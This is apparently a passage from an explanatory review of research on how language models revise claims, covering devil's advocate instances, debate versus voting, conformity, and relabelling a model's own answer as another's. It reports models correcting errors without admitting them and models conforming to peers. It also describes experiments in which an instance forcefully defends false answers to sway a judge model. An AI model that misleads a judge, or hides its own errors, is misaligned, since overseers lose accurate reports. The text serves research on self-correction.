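Doubao without reasoning answered "uncertain" more often, up from 34% to 49%. Its average share of wrong answers fell from about 19% to 11%, but its share of right answers fell by about the same amount. This could be worthwhile where a wrong answer does far more harm than no answer. Tetlock and colleagues considered whether people might respond to an unknown audience in a similar way, by moving to the middle of the scale. A sentence about unknown reviewers could likewise make a model hedge more without making it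 think better.

Telling a model to disregard the user's opinion also differs from giving it an audience whose views it doesn't know, because the opinion is still in the context. A developer who controls the prompt may find it simpler to remove the opinion.

### The missing experiment

To test whether an unknown audience helps a model revise its claims, an experimenter could have the model answer about 2,000 questions with no mention of reviewers, then copy each conversation several times and add a different message to each copy.

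| Condition | Message after the model's answer |
|---|---|
| Review only | "Your answer may be right or wrong. Keep it or change it." |
| Reasons | The review message, plus "Justify your decision." |
| Audience | The reasons message, plus "Reviewers will read your justification." |
| Unknown audience | The audience message, plus "You do not know their views." |
| Approving audience | The audience message, plus "They believe your first answer was right." |
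| Disapproving audience | The audience message, plus "They believe your first answer was wrong." |

The most important comparison is between telling the model it must answer to an unknown audience and only asking it for reasons. Without this comparison, the experimenter can't tell whether an improvement came from the audience or from the request to justify the decision. The experimenter should also record how much the model writes in each condition, since any benefit might come from longer reasoning.

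A model with 70% initial accuracy will start with about 1,400 right claims and 600 wrong ones. At the usual 5% significance threshold, this gives at least an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the false-retraction rate from 10% to 7%, or a rise in the correction rate from 40% to 50%. The experimenter should count hedged answers and explicit admissions separately, because telling the model about an audience might change how it describes its errors without helping it find them.

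All of these messages come after the first answer, so another set of trials should announce the reviewers before the question. The early announcement could improve the first answers and leave fewer errors to correct. The correction rate alone would then be misleading, and final accuracy would be a fairer measure. To study timing separately, the experimenter could insert the same prewritten answer under the model's role label in every conversation and change only whether the announcement comes before or after it.

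The model would be using the reviewers' opinions as hints if the approving audience made it keep more answers, the disapproving audience made it change more, and the unknown audience had the same effect as asking for reasons. Hiding those opinions would then only remove the hints. If the unknown audience raised the correction rate without raising false retractions, the experimenter could then compare accountability for process with accountability for outcome, and vary the reviewers' reason for asking. It would also be worth adding irrelevant details to some questions to test whether the model, like Tetlock and Boettger's students, gives them more weight when it is told it must justify its answers.

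## Assigning a devil's advocate

A developer can have one model instance argue against a claim that another has made, rather than mention unknown reviewers and leave the model to work out their objections. The Catholic Church introduced this role in 1587, when it began having someone argue against each candidate for sainthood. Experiments on people suggest that an appointed critic can help a group, but less than one who sincerely disagrees. Many studies have examined model instances that debate each other, but very few have examined an instance told to disagree.

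### Assigned critics and sincere ones

Researchers have mostly compared two ways of building disagreement into a group's planning. A devil's advocate criticises the favoured plan, whereas in *dialectical inquiry* the critic also proposes a rival one. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviews 52 studies from fifty years of this research, along with a 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk. The experiments, mostly on students, favoured the devil's advocate, while case studies of practising managers supported dialectical inquiry.

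The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that an appointed critic could replace a real one. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), she describes a 1998 experiment in which groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. Every participant favoured a low sum. The researchers had written all the messages that each participant saw. In two versions of the experiment, one apparent member of the group argued for a high sum in the same words. Participants in one version believed that this was the member's own opinion, while those in the other believed that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

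Participants who faced the sincere dissenter wrote down more thoughts of their own, covering both sides, while those who faced the advocate wrote more in defence of their original view. This compares the advocate only with a sincere dissenter, so it doesn't establish that an advocate is worse than no critic.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether the advocate's own opinion mattered. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, after which the participants listed as many solutions as they could. Some knew that the advocate privately agreed with the majority, some knew that she believed what she was arguing, and some didn't know her opinion. What they knew about her opinion made no difference. Only a sincere dissenter, whom no experimenter had asked to argue, led people to produce more solutions and more creative ones.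 She did better even than the advocate who was known to believe the same thing, though both used the same script and the experimenter's request was the only difference between them.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 employees and managers into groups of three whose members either all preferred the same option or disagreed from the start. Here too, real disagreement was more effective than a devil's advocate, this time at preventing a one-sided search for information. But the two can work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that groups became less inclined to persist with a losing investment when their members disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate.

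Nemeth's experiments show that listeners can treat identical arguments differently depending on why someone is making them. None of the measures shows whether people reached a more accurate conclusion, since a compensation case has no agreed answer.

### Why people discount the role

Assigned advocates often argue badly. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* cites research in which people struggled to make points they didn't believe, and other group members sometimes disliked them for constantly objecting. Business Standard's *Book Extract* adds that an assigned advocate has little to gain from pressing the challenge. These problems can't explain Nemeth's results, because her advocates and dissenters used the same script. She suggests that people engage less with someone who is playing a role, partly because they can't hope to change that person's mind.

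It is also reasonable, up to a point, to discount an objection because the critic was assigned to make it. A critic told to oppose every claim objects whether or not the claim is wrong, so the objection is no sign of error in itself, just as asking "Could you be wrong?" after every answer is not. Now suppose a critic objects only when it finds a problem. If a model makes 700 right claims and 300 wrong ones, and the critic objects to 20% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones, it raises 140 + 210 = 350 objections. Of the claims it objects to, 60% are wrong, compared with 30% of all the claims. A listener can therefore learn something from this critic's objection before reading it, but has to judge the assigned critic's objections entirely by their arguments.

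This can't be the whole explanation either, since some participants in the 2001 experiment knew that the advocate believed what she said. But it does raise the question of whether developers should tell the answering model that the critic was assigned to object. A model that doesn't know this may take the objection as a sign of error and give up a right claim, while one that knows may dismiss a good objection. An experimenter could run a simple counterpart of Nemeth's experiment by giving a model the same objection after both right and wrong claims, described either as an assignment or as another model's own view.

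### Writing the roles

These wordings are illustrations.

| Role | What the prompt might say |
|---|---|
| Answerer | "Answer the question and give your reasons." |
| Advocate that must oppose | "Make the strongest case that this answer is wrong." |
| Advocate that may pass | "Look for a specific mistake in this answer. If you find none, reply 'No objection'." |
| Judge | "The critic had orders to object to every answer. Check the objection, then keep or change the answer." |

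If one instance plays every role, it has already seen its own defence of the answer when it writes the criticism. The developer can avoid this by using a second instance as the critic and not showing it the defence. Instances with the same weights tend to share errors, so the developer can also use a different model as the critic.

An advocate that must oppose makes sense when someone else will consider both sides. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) uses two model instances this way to grade essays. One describes only an essay's strengths, the other sees that argument and describes only weaknesses, and neither may give a score. If the answering model will act on the criticism, an advocate that may decline to object is safer, for the reasons explained below.

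Extra rounds let the answerer reply to an objection and the advocate respond. They also give each more chances to persuade the other, so a developer who wants to preserve a disagreement should keep the exchange short.

After the advocate objects, someone has to decide whether the claim is right. Voting makes little sense when one of the two members was told to disagree. The answerer can decide, but it has its own claim to defend, and a separate judge has to rely on arguments it may be unable to check. If a test could answer the question, the developer should run it and use the advocate's objections to suggest what to test.

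In 2023 Liang and colleagues proposed debate as a remedy for models that stay fixed on their first answer. *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (Bilgin, Sami and colleagues, 2025) describes debate as two model instances arguing for contrasting views, with a third agent or another evaluation procedure determining which argument is more persuasive. In 2024 Ke and colleagues assigned one instance the role of devil's advocate in simulated clinical discussions.

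### Tests of the role itself

*Can AI agents make law?* (2026) comes closest to a controlled test of the role. In its 40 sessions, AI agents with assigned characters debated and voted on the clauses of a constitution. Only some sessions included an adversary, called the Hegemon, and its presence had no measurable effect on the content of the clauses.

The Hegemon did not stay in character in two of the model families, Mistral and Elephant, but this alone doesn't explain the result, because the adversary had no effect in the other families either. With forty sessions spread over several families, the study could have missed a small effect. It also measured the content of the clauses, which can't be right or wrong in the way a factual claim can. The lapses in character are still a good reason to read some transcripts before crediting an advocate with any effect, since a model may drift into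 agreement even when prompted to oppose.

A developer might also try to make the answerer more receptive. Bilgin and colleagues told three models to be open-minded to varying degrees. Across 46 cases, they gave the models an initial view on whether someone had broken a professional rule and presented an opposing argument. Instructions to be more open-minded made the models change their views more often, both towards and away from the side that had won an earlier debate on the case. This resembles the stronger encouragement to switch that Zhang tested, which added more false retractions than corrections.

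### When the advocate attacks a right answer

A devil's advocate will argue for a falsehood whenever the original claim is right. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested how such arguments affect a judge. They used five fairly small open-weight models and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

For each question, one instance of a model received the right answer and explained it neutrally. A second had to defend a wrong answer forcefully, without admitting any doubt. A third, acting as judge, read both arguments in random order, picked one, and rated its confidence. Even the smaller models wrote false arguments that the judge picked, often with high confidence.

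To capture how badly a judge is misled, Agarwal and Khanna weight each decision by the judge's confidence:

weighted error rate = (total confidence in wrong decisions) / (total confidence in all decisions)

If a judge gets three of ten questions wrong with a confidence of 0.8 and the other seven right with a confidence of 0.4, its ordinary error rate is 30%. Its confidence-weighted error rate is 2.4 / 5.2, or about 46%, because it was more confident when it was wrong.

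For most models, this rate was lowest when arguments were limited to 90 to 120 words. The researchers suggest that shorter arguments gave the judge too little information and that much longer ones gave the persuader more room for rhetoric. Most models also did worse on the questions that TruthfulQA's creators had not classed as adversarial, so a developer can't assume that an ordinary-looking question is safe.

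The contest was uneven because only one side could use emotional language. The results also don't separate the effect of persuasion from the judge's own ignorance, since a judge that already believed the myth might have picked the wrong answer even if both explanations had been neutral. But the setup resembles one in which a developer assigns an advocate to argue against a model's first claim, that claim is correct, and a copy of the same model decides.

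Suppose a model answers two of the study's questions. It correctly claims that sharks can get cancer. Asked to name the historic Spanish football club that has a white and black kit and was one of the founders of La Liga, it claims the club is Real Madrid, when the correct answer is Real Union.

An advocate that must oppose both claims could say that sharks have a unique immune system, as the persuader in the study did, and that Real Madrid plays in all white. If the judge accepts both objections, the model corrects its football claim but wrongly retracts its shark claim, so it still has one right answer out of two. If the judge rejects both, nothing changes. The result improves only if the judge accepts the football objection and rejects the shark one. The judge can compare the football kit with the description in the question, while the point about sharks' immune systems, even if true,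 would not show that sharks never get cancer. An advocate allowed to pass might have raised only the football objection.

The next table shows the effect of the same difference across 1,000 claims. The judge accepts 20% of objections to right claims and 60% of objections to wrong ones, and every accepted objection to a wrong claim leads to the right answer. The advocate that is allowed to pass objects to 20% of right claims and 70% of wrong ones, like the selective critic described earlier.

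| | Advocate must oppose | Advocate may pass |
|---|---|---|
| Right claims lost, out of 700 | 140 | 28 |
| Wrong claims corrected, out of 300 | 180 | 126 |
| Final accuracy, starting from 70% | 74% | 79.8% |
| Final accuracy, starting from 95% | 79% | 93.3% |

The selective advocate corrects fewer errors but leaves the model more accurate. If the model starts at 95% accuracy, even this advocate lowers accuracy overall. These figures are invented. A judge might also accept more of the selective advocate's objections because they aren't automatic.

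### Debate compared with voting

Most research on groups of instances tests debates in which the instances exchange answers and reasons, but none is told to oppose the others. Huang and colleagues found that voting was more accurate than debate with the same number of responses, and later work has mostly agreed. According to *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Choi and colleagues (2025) concluded that voting on the initial answers explains much of the improvement that earlier studies had credited to several rounds of debate.

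Hao and colleagues ran their own comparison with five instances of GPT-4o on 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. The instances first answered separately. On questions where they disagreed, each one answered again in three separate versions of the experiment: after reviewing only its own answer, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing the others' answers and reasons. A majority vote decided the final answer. *Tokens* are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and their number roughly determines the cost.

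| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | 75.13% | 700 |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Vote after each instance reviewed its answer alone | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Vote after seeing the others' answers | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Vote after seeing the others' answers and reasons | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Full debate cost 57% more than separate reviews and was no more accurate. The group's answer was right only with debate on 107 questions, and right only with separate reviews on another 107.

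Reviewing helped here partly because it was limited to disputed questions, on which the average instance was right only 36.9% of the time. By the paper's counts, an instance reviewing alone corrected about 22% of its wrong answers and gave up about 24% of its right ones. At those rates, reviewing would lower the accuracy of any model that is right more than about 48% of the time. Disagreement between instances was an easy way to select questions for review, much like the filter Zhang trained.

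In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found slightly better results for debate. They tested three open-weight models on questions about knowledge, values and safety, with three copies of the same model in each debate. Debate beat a vote that used the same amount of compute by about one percentage point for two of the models, and by a smaller, inconclusive amount for the third. But all three copies agreed on a wrong answer more often after debating than after reviewing their answers separately, by between 3.1 and 7.4 percentage points.

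In debates of twelve rounds, the three instances' answers became so dependent on one another that together they were worth roughly one independent opinion. This is a serious problem if a user takes agreement as a sign of reliability. The pairs of o4-mini that almost always escalated a failing investment when they decided as peers may have had a similar problem.

### Conformity and correction

When an instance switches to another's answer, it may have found a better argument or simply gone along with the group. Hao and colleagues' separate reviews help to distinguish these by showing how often an instance changes its answer with nobody to follow. On the disputed questions, 37% of answers changed in these reviews. An experimenter who watched only the debate would have attributed many of those changes to persuasion.

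When the model saw other instances' answers without their reasons, it switched to one of them in 29.3% of the cases where it had kept its own answer in a solo review. The paper calls this "strict conformity", though 349 of these switches were corrections. Another 295 were false retractions, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. A further 487 answers changed only when the model could also read the reasons, and these included slightly more false retractions (166) than corrections (146).

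Some of these switches may still be due to chance. On another set of questions, three identical requests to GPT-4o produced different answers in 22.4% of the comparisons, so a model that kept its answer once might not keep it on a second try. The rates also vary by model. After a review alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

Numbers mattered a great deal. In a further test, the researchers controlled how many of an instance's four peers gave the right answer.

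| Peers with the right answer | The instance's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None of four | 5.6% |
| One of four | 14.0% |
| Two of four | 61.2% |
| Three of four | 89.2% |

A lone advocate who is right can therefore do little against three peers who agree on a different answer. This is a reason to pair the advocate with the answerer, or to give its objection to a judge without saying who agreed with whom.

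To find out when persuasion happens, Batra and colleagues interrupted a model instance after it had read its peers' messages but before it had written any reasoning, and made it answer immediately. When Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer during debate, this immediate answer already matched its final one in 65.4% of cases, compared with 22.3% when it reviewed its answers without peers. The gap was similar for Gemma and smaller for Llama. In many cases, then, the model's reasoning elaborated a choice it had effectively already made.

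So a transcript in which the answerer carefully weighs the advocate's point and then concedes may be a poor record of why it changed its answer. Experimenters can learn more by changing the message. When Batra and colleagues separated peers' answers from their reasoning, the reasoning influenced the models more than the answers did. Information about a peer's track record also affected the models more than information about its professional status. The influence of reasoning suggests that an advocate's fluent argument can do harm even if the prompt forbids the advocate to propose an alternative answer.

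### Protecting a correct minority

A majority vote discards the right answer when only a minority of the instances give it. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao et al., 2026) measured how often this happens with three models from different companies. The models also had different roles, including a cautious auditor and a challenger who explores unconventional ideas. Each model answered alone and then debated for two rounds. The final vote was two to one on 686 of 1,754 questions, and the minority was right in 175 of those cases. The majority was right on 74.3% of all questions. Siding with the minority in exactly those 175 cases would have raised this to 84.3%.

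Always siding with the minority would do far more harm than good, so He and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether the minority is right. It uses features of the debate, such as whether the minority kept its position throughout and whether it introduced new arguments. When overturning a vote changed whether the answer was correct, the classifier was right 81.2% of the time, so it corrected about four wrong answers for every right answer it lost. A language model that read the debates and decided whether to overturn the vote sided with more correct minorities, but it also overturned so many correct majorities that overall accuracy fell.

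He and colleagues attribute the judge's failure to blind spots it shares with the debaters, and present their classifier as a way to avoid them. But the classifier is not fully independent of language models, because eight of its 22 features are GPT-4o's ratings of the quality of the arguments. The researchers also chose the threshold for overturning a vote separately for each set of questions to maximise the gain, so the gain may be smaller on new questions. Training such a classifier also requires debates whose right answers are known.

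*Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEAR, a method that intervenes earlier. After each round of debate, one controller selects which of the other models' responses each model will see, and a second adjusts the randomness of that model's next answer. Both controllers are trained on whether the debate ends in the right answer. Wu and colleagues report that DEAR is more accurate than existing debate methods and uses fewer tokens.

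Blocking influence indiscriminately is less promising. Hao and colleagues tried an intervention that did not depend on which answers were right. It reduced both harmful and useful switches, and they detected no gain in accuracy.

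## Presenting the claim as someone else's

A critic or judge receives the answering model's claim as someone else's text. A developer can change only this apparent source, keeping the same model and wording, by moving the claim from the model's turn into a user's message. This is the smallest version of handing a decision to a new person. People remember what they said, so psychologists can't do the same with them, but a developer can edit a model's context so that nothing marks the claim as the model's own.

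Presenting the claim as someone else's can have a large effect, but most of the evidence comes from planted errors, and the results for models' natural errors are much weaker.

### One error, two labels

In *Self-Correction Bench*, the independent researcher Ken Tsui put the same wrong answer either at the start of the model's own turn, which the model could then continue, or in the user's message, to which the model replied. For example, the answer 3 to "What is 1 + 1?" was presented as either the model's or the user's.

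A model that can't add will fail in both versions. If it corrects the user's error and leaves its own, it had the necessary knowledge and didn't use it. Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected as the model's own) / (share corrected as the user's)

Suppose a model corrects 80% of the errors when they appear as the user's and 28% when they appear as its own. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. A score of 0% means the model corrects both equally often, and 100% means it corrects none of its own errors. Because the score is a ratio, it can be high even when the difference in percentage points is small. On the hardest problems, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 18.1% of the user's errors and 2.0% of its own, which gives a blind spot of 89% from a difference of 16 points.

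Tsui tested 14 open-weight models without reasoning and found an average blind spot of 64.5%. The questions included 286 trivial ones, 1,313 school mathematics problems with a mistake inserted by GPT-4.1, and 448 harder problems with real mistakes made by a language model. The table gives the average share of problems the models answered correctly.

| Where the error appeared | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
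|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's own turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| In the model's own turn, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| In the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

Adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

It isn't clear how much of this has to do with authorship. A model that has just written a complete answer can stop, as it did in the example Tsui prints, but a model that has just received a user's message has to write something. The two versions therefore differ in whose turn it is as well as in who made the error, and Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these factors. Being able to stop might explain why the models varied so much on trivial questions. Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-32B with reasoning turned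 off corrected 0.4%, even though it could very likely do the arithmetic.

"Wait" may help partly by making the model continue. It also suggests that something is wrong, as do "But" and "However". Comparing these words with a neutral continuation such as "So" would have shown how much that suggestion contributes.

Every planted answer was also wrong, so the experiment can't show how often adding "Wait" makes a model retract a correct answer. Until someone tests this on a few thousand correct answers, developers should be as cautious with "Wait" as with "Are you sure?"

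### Training and the role label

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to train chat models. People who write or choose these examples prefer polished answers, so few examples contain a mistake followed by a correction. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in several training sets. The median example contained none in five sets for ordinary chat models, while the medians were 30 and 170 in two large sets of reasoning-model output. Reasoning examples are much longer, which must account for some of the difference.

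A training experiment by Tsui gives better support. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. On school mathematics, the share of its own errors that it corrected rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, while the share of the user's errors that it corrected fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. That fall also makes the blind spot look smaller, but most of the change came from the improvement on its own errors. Over 98% of the training examples were not about mathematics, so the model seems to have picked up a general habit of rechecking its work.

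Tsui also looked for the label's effect inside two small models. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Tsui recorded the activations at the end of each error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's message, and averaged the differences. Subtracting this average from the activations while the model processed an error in its own turn, a technique called *steering*, should make the model process the error more like one from the user.

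On school mathematics, the strongest steering raised the share of their own errors that the models corrected from 1.9% to 31.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 19.0% to 60.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Steering in a random direction barely changed either figure. The role label therefore affects correction, but steering closed only part of the gap. When the same errors were presented as the user's, Llama corrected 65.2% of them and Qwen 89.5%. When Tsui steered Llama this strongly, it sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new assistant turn before making its correction, as if it were replying to a message. This fits the idea that the difference partly depends on whose turn it is.

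"Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it evidently works in a different way. Combining it with a change of label might therefore be more effective than either alone, though nobody seems to have tried this.

### Errors the models made themselves

Tsui also tested three small models on natural errors from existing collections of their answers. The models had already failed to correct these errors, so the share corrected in their own turn was zero by definition. Tsui then presented each wrong answer in a user's message.

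| Model | Type of error | Number of errors | Corrected as the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Mathematical | 198 | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematical | 172 | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematical | 274 | 9.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematical, second collection | 138 | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Factual | 76 | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 130 | 10.8% |

The models left about nine in ten of their errors uncorrected even when the errors appeared to be someone else's. Some of the mathematical problems were very hard, but leaving out the olympiad-level ones in the first collection raised the shares of errors corrected only to between 10.5% and 12.5%. The more likely reason is that a model tends to repeat its own errors on review, even when they are attributed to someone else.

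Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. That is reasonable, but the label may not have caused all of the corrections. The collections contain these answers because the models got them wrong once, and the models would probably answer some of the questions correctly on any second attempt. Having them answer each question again from scratch would have measured how many.

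With correction rates this low, even a few false retractions can cancel the gain. By the break-even formula, a model that corrects 10.8% of its errors, the best result, loses accuracy overall if it gives up more than 4.6% of its right answers when it starts with 70% right, or more than about 0.6% when it starts with 95% right. These were small models, and a stronger one might recognise more of its own errors. Still, the 64.5% blind spot on planted errors is not a reason to expect a gain of similar size in ordinary use, and Tsui doesn't claim that it is.

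### Correcting an error without mentioning it

Relabelling can also affect whether a model says a claim was wrong. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) measured this as well as final accuracy in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into text marked as the model's own thoughts, and kept only the tasks in which the model carried on without correcting it. Then they asked the model to audit its reasoning and identify any wrong intermediate result.

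In the baseline, the false step appeared only in the model's thoughts. In the other versions, the researchers repeated it word for word just before the request, as a user's message, as the output of a calculator, or in a system message tagged "memory". They tested 12 combinations of model and type of task, with 30 tasks in each. In ten combinations, at least one of these labels significantly raised how often the model explicitly identified the step as wrong. The most effective label in each of the ten raised it by 23 to 93 percentage points.

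Choosing the best label after seeing the results somewhat overstates the gains, and with 30 tasks, a single task changes a score by 3.3 points. But nine of the ten results remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and many of the differences are too large to be due to chance. The table shows the arithmetic results for two models.

| Where the false step was repeated | Qwen2.5-72B called it wrong | Qwen2.5-72B's final answer was right | Llama-3.3-70B called it wrong | Llama-3.3-70B's final answer was right |
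|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 16.7% | 76.7% | 0% | 70.0% |
| User's message | 43.3% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Calculator's output | 43.3% | 76.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Message tagged "memory" | 70.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 56.7% |

Without relabelling, Llama reached the right final answer in 21 of 30 tasks by working out the answer again, but it never flagged the earlier step as wrong.

Relabelling produced no comparable gain in final accuracy. None of the changes was statistically significant, though 30 tasks are too few to rule out moderate ones. With the "memory" tag, Llama called the step wrong most often but had its lowest final accuracy, 13.3 points below the baseline. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that names a replacement value sometimes gets stuck with a wrong one, when it could still have reached the right answer by silently starting again. The drop could also be chance,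 since the plausible range runs from a loss of 33 points to a gain of 7.

Even when relabelling succeeds, the model does not quite admit its error explicitly. It typically responds that the memory contains a certain value and that the value is incorrect. This identifies and rejects the claim but attributes it to the memory, so a user may not realise that the model had stated the same thing earlier.

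### What the label contributes

Repeating a claim draws attention to it, whatever the label, so Chen and colleagues tested the effect of repeating the false step inside Qwen2.5-72B's own thoughts. Repetition alone explained little of the "memory" tag's effect, since the model called the step wrong in 23.3% of cases after this repetition, compared with 16.7% without it and 70.0% with the tag.

The role label alone doesn't explain the gain either. Setting the claim off in plain brackets raised the rate to 33.3%, and putting it in a system message under a nonsense tag did no better, at 30.0%. Much of the remaining gain came from the word "memory", or a similar one such as "retrieved", which raised the rate to 63.3%. Such a tag may let the model refer to the claim by name. Chen and colleagues argue for this kind of explanation because general warnings didn't work. Telling Qwen that its previous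 thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3.3%.

The wording of the request mattered too. When the researchers told Qwen to point out any wrong intermediate value by name, it did so in 33.3% of cases without relabelling and 40.0% with the "memory" tag, a difference of two tasks out of 30. A developer who wants explicit admissions should probably try asking for them directly before building anything more elaborate.

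As in Tsui's main test, all the claims were wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often a model would reject a correct claim under the same labels. They found that models seldom adopted a false claim just because it came from an outside source, but this depends on the prompt. When Qwen was told to treat the memory as true without checking it, it adopted 70% of false claims, up from 3.3%.

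### Ratings of right and wrong code

Khullar and colleagues' experiments help fill this gap because they included right answers. GPT-5 wrote code changes to fix real software problems and rated each change for correctness. Automatic tests established which changes worked.

The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working code changes from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working change gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every working change is rated higher than every failing one.

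| Where GPT-5 rated its code | AUROC | Pairs ranked wrongly, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| In a new conversation, as a proposal from the user | 0.99 | 1 |
| In the turn after writing it | 0.92 | 8 |
| In the same turn as writing it | 0.89 | 11 |

When GPT-5 rated its own work, its ratings of failing code rose more than its ratings of working code, so a developer could not recover the lost accuracy by requiring a higher rating before accepting any code. That adjustment would have worked if every rating had risen by a similar amount, because the AUROC would then have stayed at 0.99.

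This is the best evidence that presenting a claim as someone else's can make a model more discerning, not just more critical. But GPT-5 was rating code, and the researchers didn't ask it to keep or change anything afterwards. The new conversation also removed everything else GPT-5 had written while working on the problem, so the effect can't be attributed to the label alone.

As described earlier, telling a model who wrote the code had little effect. Putting the code in the model's own previous turn didn't always distort its ratings either. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code this way, the AUROC was still 0.99. The distortion was strongest when a model judged something it had actually written. An automatic reviewer tested on another model's code may therefore look excellent and then do noticeably worse on its own.

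By contrast, the models Tsui tested had a large blind spot for planted errors, even though they hadn't made those errors themselves. The difference may come from the task. Khullar and colleagues always asked for a rating, so the model had to consider the code. Tsui's models weren't asked to check anything in their own turn, so they had to interrupt themselves to correct an error.

### Hiding the first answer

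A developer can also delete the first answer without attributing it to anyone else. Dharshan Kumaran and his co-authors tried this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitude of cities. They then showed it the conversation again, with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx", and asked for a final answer.

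The second prompt also contained advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy. The advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it, or was blank. Averaged over all these versions, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was shown. When the first answer was shown and the advice was blank, Gemma never changed its answer.

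Some of the changes Gemma made when the answer was hidden were due to chance, and showing the answer prevented even these. That isn't necessarily a fault, since an answer that changes at random is no better than one that stays the same. The rates also count both corrections and false retractions, so they don't establish that hiding the answer made Gemma more accurate.

To judge whether a change was justified, Kumaran and colleagues calculated how confident the model ought to be after the advice. Suppose it is 75% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should become

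(0.75 × 0.30) / (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70) = 0.56

It should keep its answer, though with much less confidence. If it had been only 65% sure, the same calculation would give 0.44, and it should switch.

By this standard, the models gave too much weight to advice that disagreed with them, compared with advice that agreed. Seeing their own first answer counteracted this by raising their confidence in it. Hiding the answer therefore removes that added confidence but leaves the models oversensitive to contradiction, which could make them more likely to accept a false claim from a critic or user.

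If a developer presents a model's wrong answer as the work of another model with a good record, the model may accept it because of that record. It seems safer not to say how reliable the source is.

### Reasoning models

The four studies appear to disagree about whether reasoning models have this problem.

| Study | What the model judged | Findings on reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| *Self-Correction Bench* | Planted errors | The blind spot was small, and sometimes negative. |
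| Chen and colleagues | Planted false steps | DeepSeek-R1 called the step wrong every time, without relabelling. Qwen3-30B did so in 53.3% of cases, and 83.3% with the "memory" tag. |
| Khullar and colleagues | Mostly the model's own work | GPT-5 was worse at judging its own code in its own turn. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason had no consistent effect on its bias. |
| Kumaran and colleagues | The model's own answers | OpenAI's o1-preview was reluctant to change an answer it could see. |

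Most of the disagreement disappears when the errors are sorted by origin. Reasoning models usually cope well with errors planted by someone else, but still favour their own output. This agrees with the earlier evidence on DeepSeek-R1, which recovered from planted errors in its reasoning but struggled to improve its own wrong responses. Qwen3-30B is an exception, and the studies used different tasks and measures, so this pattern is only a plausible reading. Some samples were also small, and the DeepSeek-R1 result rests on 57 trials across all the labels.

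Reasoning training may have much the same effect as adding "Wait". When errors were planted in its own turn, the ordinary chat model DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer in 56.7% of cases, and in 90.2% with "Wait" added. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached 90.8% without it. Results were similarly close for several other pairs of models. A developer who already uses a reasoning model therefore has little to gain from adding the word, at least for errors of this kind.

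### Moving a claim in practice

The simplest method is to copy the model's answer into a user message and ask the model to check it. The wording must not make the claim sound like the user's opinion. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, models often adopted users' false suggestions. Tsui's models readily contradicted users about arithmetic, but they may have needed to rely less on the user because arithmetic is easy to check. When a claim is harder to verify, it is better to present it without attributing it to anyone.

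| Wording | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| "Here is a proposed answer. It may be right or wrong. Check it." | Gives no hint about the source or the result |
| "I think the answer is B. Check it." | Invites agreement with the user |
| "Another model, which is usually right, answered B. Check it." | Adds a reputation that may carry too much weight |
| "Someone made a mistake here. Find it." | Encourages the model to retract right answers |

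Leaving the claim unattributed also avoids falsely labelling it as a calculator's output, a label that could backfire if the prompt elsewhere tells the model to trust its tools.

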